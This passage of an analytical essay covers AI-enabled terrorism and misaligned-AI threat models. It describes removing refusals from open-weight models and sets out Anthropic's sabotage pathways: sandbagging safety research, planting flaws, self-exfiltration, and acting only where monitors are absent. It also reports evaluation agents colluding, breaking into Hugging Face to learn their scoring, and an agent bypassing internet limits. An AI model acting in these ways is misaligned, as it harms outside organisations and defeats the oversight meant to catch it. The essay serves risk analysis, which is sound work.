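Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks the best combinations of safeguards on closed models make consistent misuse very difficult. Removing an open-weight model's refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most, and about 15,000 models altered this way are already available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

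His statements suggest some ways to check whether he is right.

| Casper's expectation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The attackers use an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one | Investigators trace the first major attack to a closed model with state-of-the-art safeguards |
| The attack is cyber, biological or chemical | The first major event is a bombing or shooting that AI helped to plan |
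| An open-weight model may match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026 | In early 2027, the best open-weight model still does clearly worse on the same tests |
| There are credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not already | Several quiet years would weaken this, but they couldn't refute it |

The first expectation is useful only if someone rates the safeguards before an attack. Otherwise people could treat the attack as proof that the safeguards were poor, and the prediction could never fail. The paper's subject also depends on what "AI-enabled" means. If terrorists ask a chatbot one question and then follow a manual they already had, investigators would have to decide whether the chatbot made any difference.

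The second expectation is the most open to challenge, because terrorists already use AI for conventional violence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in Nigeria. They said they had used leading AI systems since 2023 to improve their weapons, tactics and security, and that AI played an important part in how they learned to arm drones. The article also reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office got four leading chatbots to produce viable plans for attacks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should therefore give conventional threats about as much weight as CBRN threats.

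Other specialists expect smaller effects. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's influence will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. An article summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* finds limited evidence that AI significantly improves terrorist operations, and notes that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools.

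This argument lacks a measurement of performance, one of Goldstein and Sastry's stages. The government's test establishes plausibility, and the interviews are evidence of observed use. The former fighters believe AI helped them, but that doesn't show how much worse they would have done without it. The interviews still justify testing for conventional attacks, because they give developers an actor and a set of uses to test against.

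### When the AI system is the source of the harm

All of these cases start with a person who wants to do harm. Threat models of misaligned AI replace that person with the AI system. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes such a system by its misaligned motive, harmful capabilities and ability to evade monitoring. It combines these into 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, giving 400 test cases.

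Ordinary methods for tracking attackers don't transfer easily to AI agents. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no network of associates to map, that its intent comes from training that outsiders may not be able to inspect, and that it could gather resources in hours, while a human campaign takes weeks or months.

In October 2025, Anthropic, whose safety policy had mainly addressed human misuse, published a pilot assessment that rated misalignment risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the danger as "Autonomy threat model 1: Sabotage", and the August edition calls it "misalignment in high-stakes settings". In this threat model, an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes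 serious harm more likely later.

News coverage of Anthropic's threat models can confuse readers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Threat Model 1 as covering catastrophic harms such as help with biological weapons, although Anthropic treats those harms separately. Accounts also differ on whether the August report has three threat models or four, apparently because some writers count known and new weapons separately.

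*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how Anthropic reasons about threat model 1. The company considers eight pathways. A model might hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. It might plant flaws in code or training data to help future misaligned models. It might also copy itself out of the company, run undetected inside it, or undermine other AI developers or major governments.

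Anthropic estimates the risk from unintended misalignment roughly as the chance that a given kind of misalignment exists, times the harm it would do, times the chance that nobody stops it in time.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would it get past Anthropic's defences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Unlikely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat unlikely |
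| Unknown and severe, but only in some situations | One combined rating for existence and harm: low | Included in the combined rating | Unlikely |

Most of these judgements depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic has not noticed severe misalignment, which is reassuring if the claim is true, because it probably would have noticed. Otherwise, several ratings in the table would be wrong at once.

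Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would try to cause harm several times, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. Suppose a model makes ten independent attempts, each with a 50 per cent chance of being monitored, and monitoring catches half of the attempts it covers. The chance of catching at least one is then $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94 per cent. But if the model can tell where the monitors are and acts only elsewhere, the chance is zero, however many attempts it makes.

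In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). According to a LessWrong post, an incident involving OpenAI's agents had also made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would appear only in models deliberately trained for it.

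### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation scored them.

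Threat models for cyberattacks usually start with a malicious person who chooses a victim. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face, so a safeguard that looks for bad intentions in a user's request would have found none. Trying to do well on a test was enough to lead the agents to attack, even without a wish to harm anyone.

OpenAI had also assumed that the test was isolated. Evaluators give a model powerful tools and remove some of its safeguards because they expect any damage to stay inside the test environment. When that assumption fails, the evaluation can cause harm, including to companies that never agreed to take part.

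The agents' cooperation also undermined the assumption that each agent can be treated as a separate attempt. An evaluator who assumes this of 1,200 agents will underestimate them if they can share what they learn and divide the work.

OpenAI traced the attack to its agents a week after it ended and four days after the victim had made it public. This weakens any general assumption that a developer will be the first to notice what its agents are doing, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's monitoring would have been equally slow.

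The incident is hard to place in the usual categories of risk. Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment depends on what the AI knows, and METR's account doesn't settle what these agents knew. None of Anthropic's eight pathways quite describes an attack on an outside company to learn about a test score. The pathways are meant to cover catastrophes, and this attack was far from one, but the same kind of attack could do much more damage if the agents were more capable or the victim were a hospital.

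OpenAI responded by tightening its controls, and by 7 August it had paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet them, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Path to Astra* records that OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

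Despite these changes, an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

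Pausing evaluations gives a developer time to repair a test environment, but the next environment will also depend on assumptions about what the agents can reach. Before running a cyber evaluation, a developer should write a threat model for the evaluation itself, with the tested model as the threat actor and outside organisations among the possible victims. The developer should also decide in advance who can stop the test, and how an outside organisation can reach that person if it notices an attack first.
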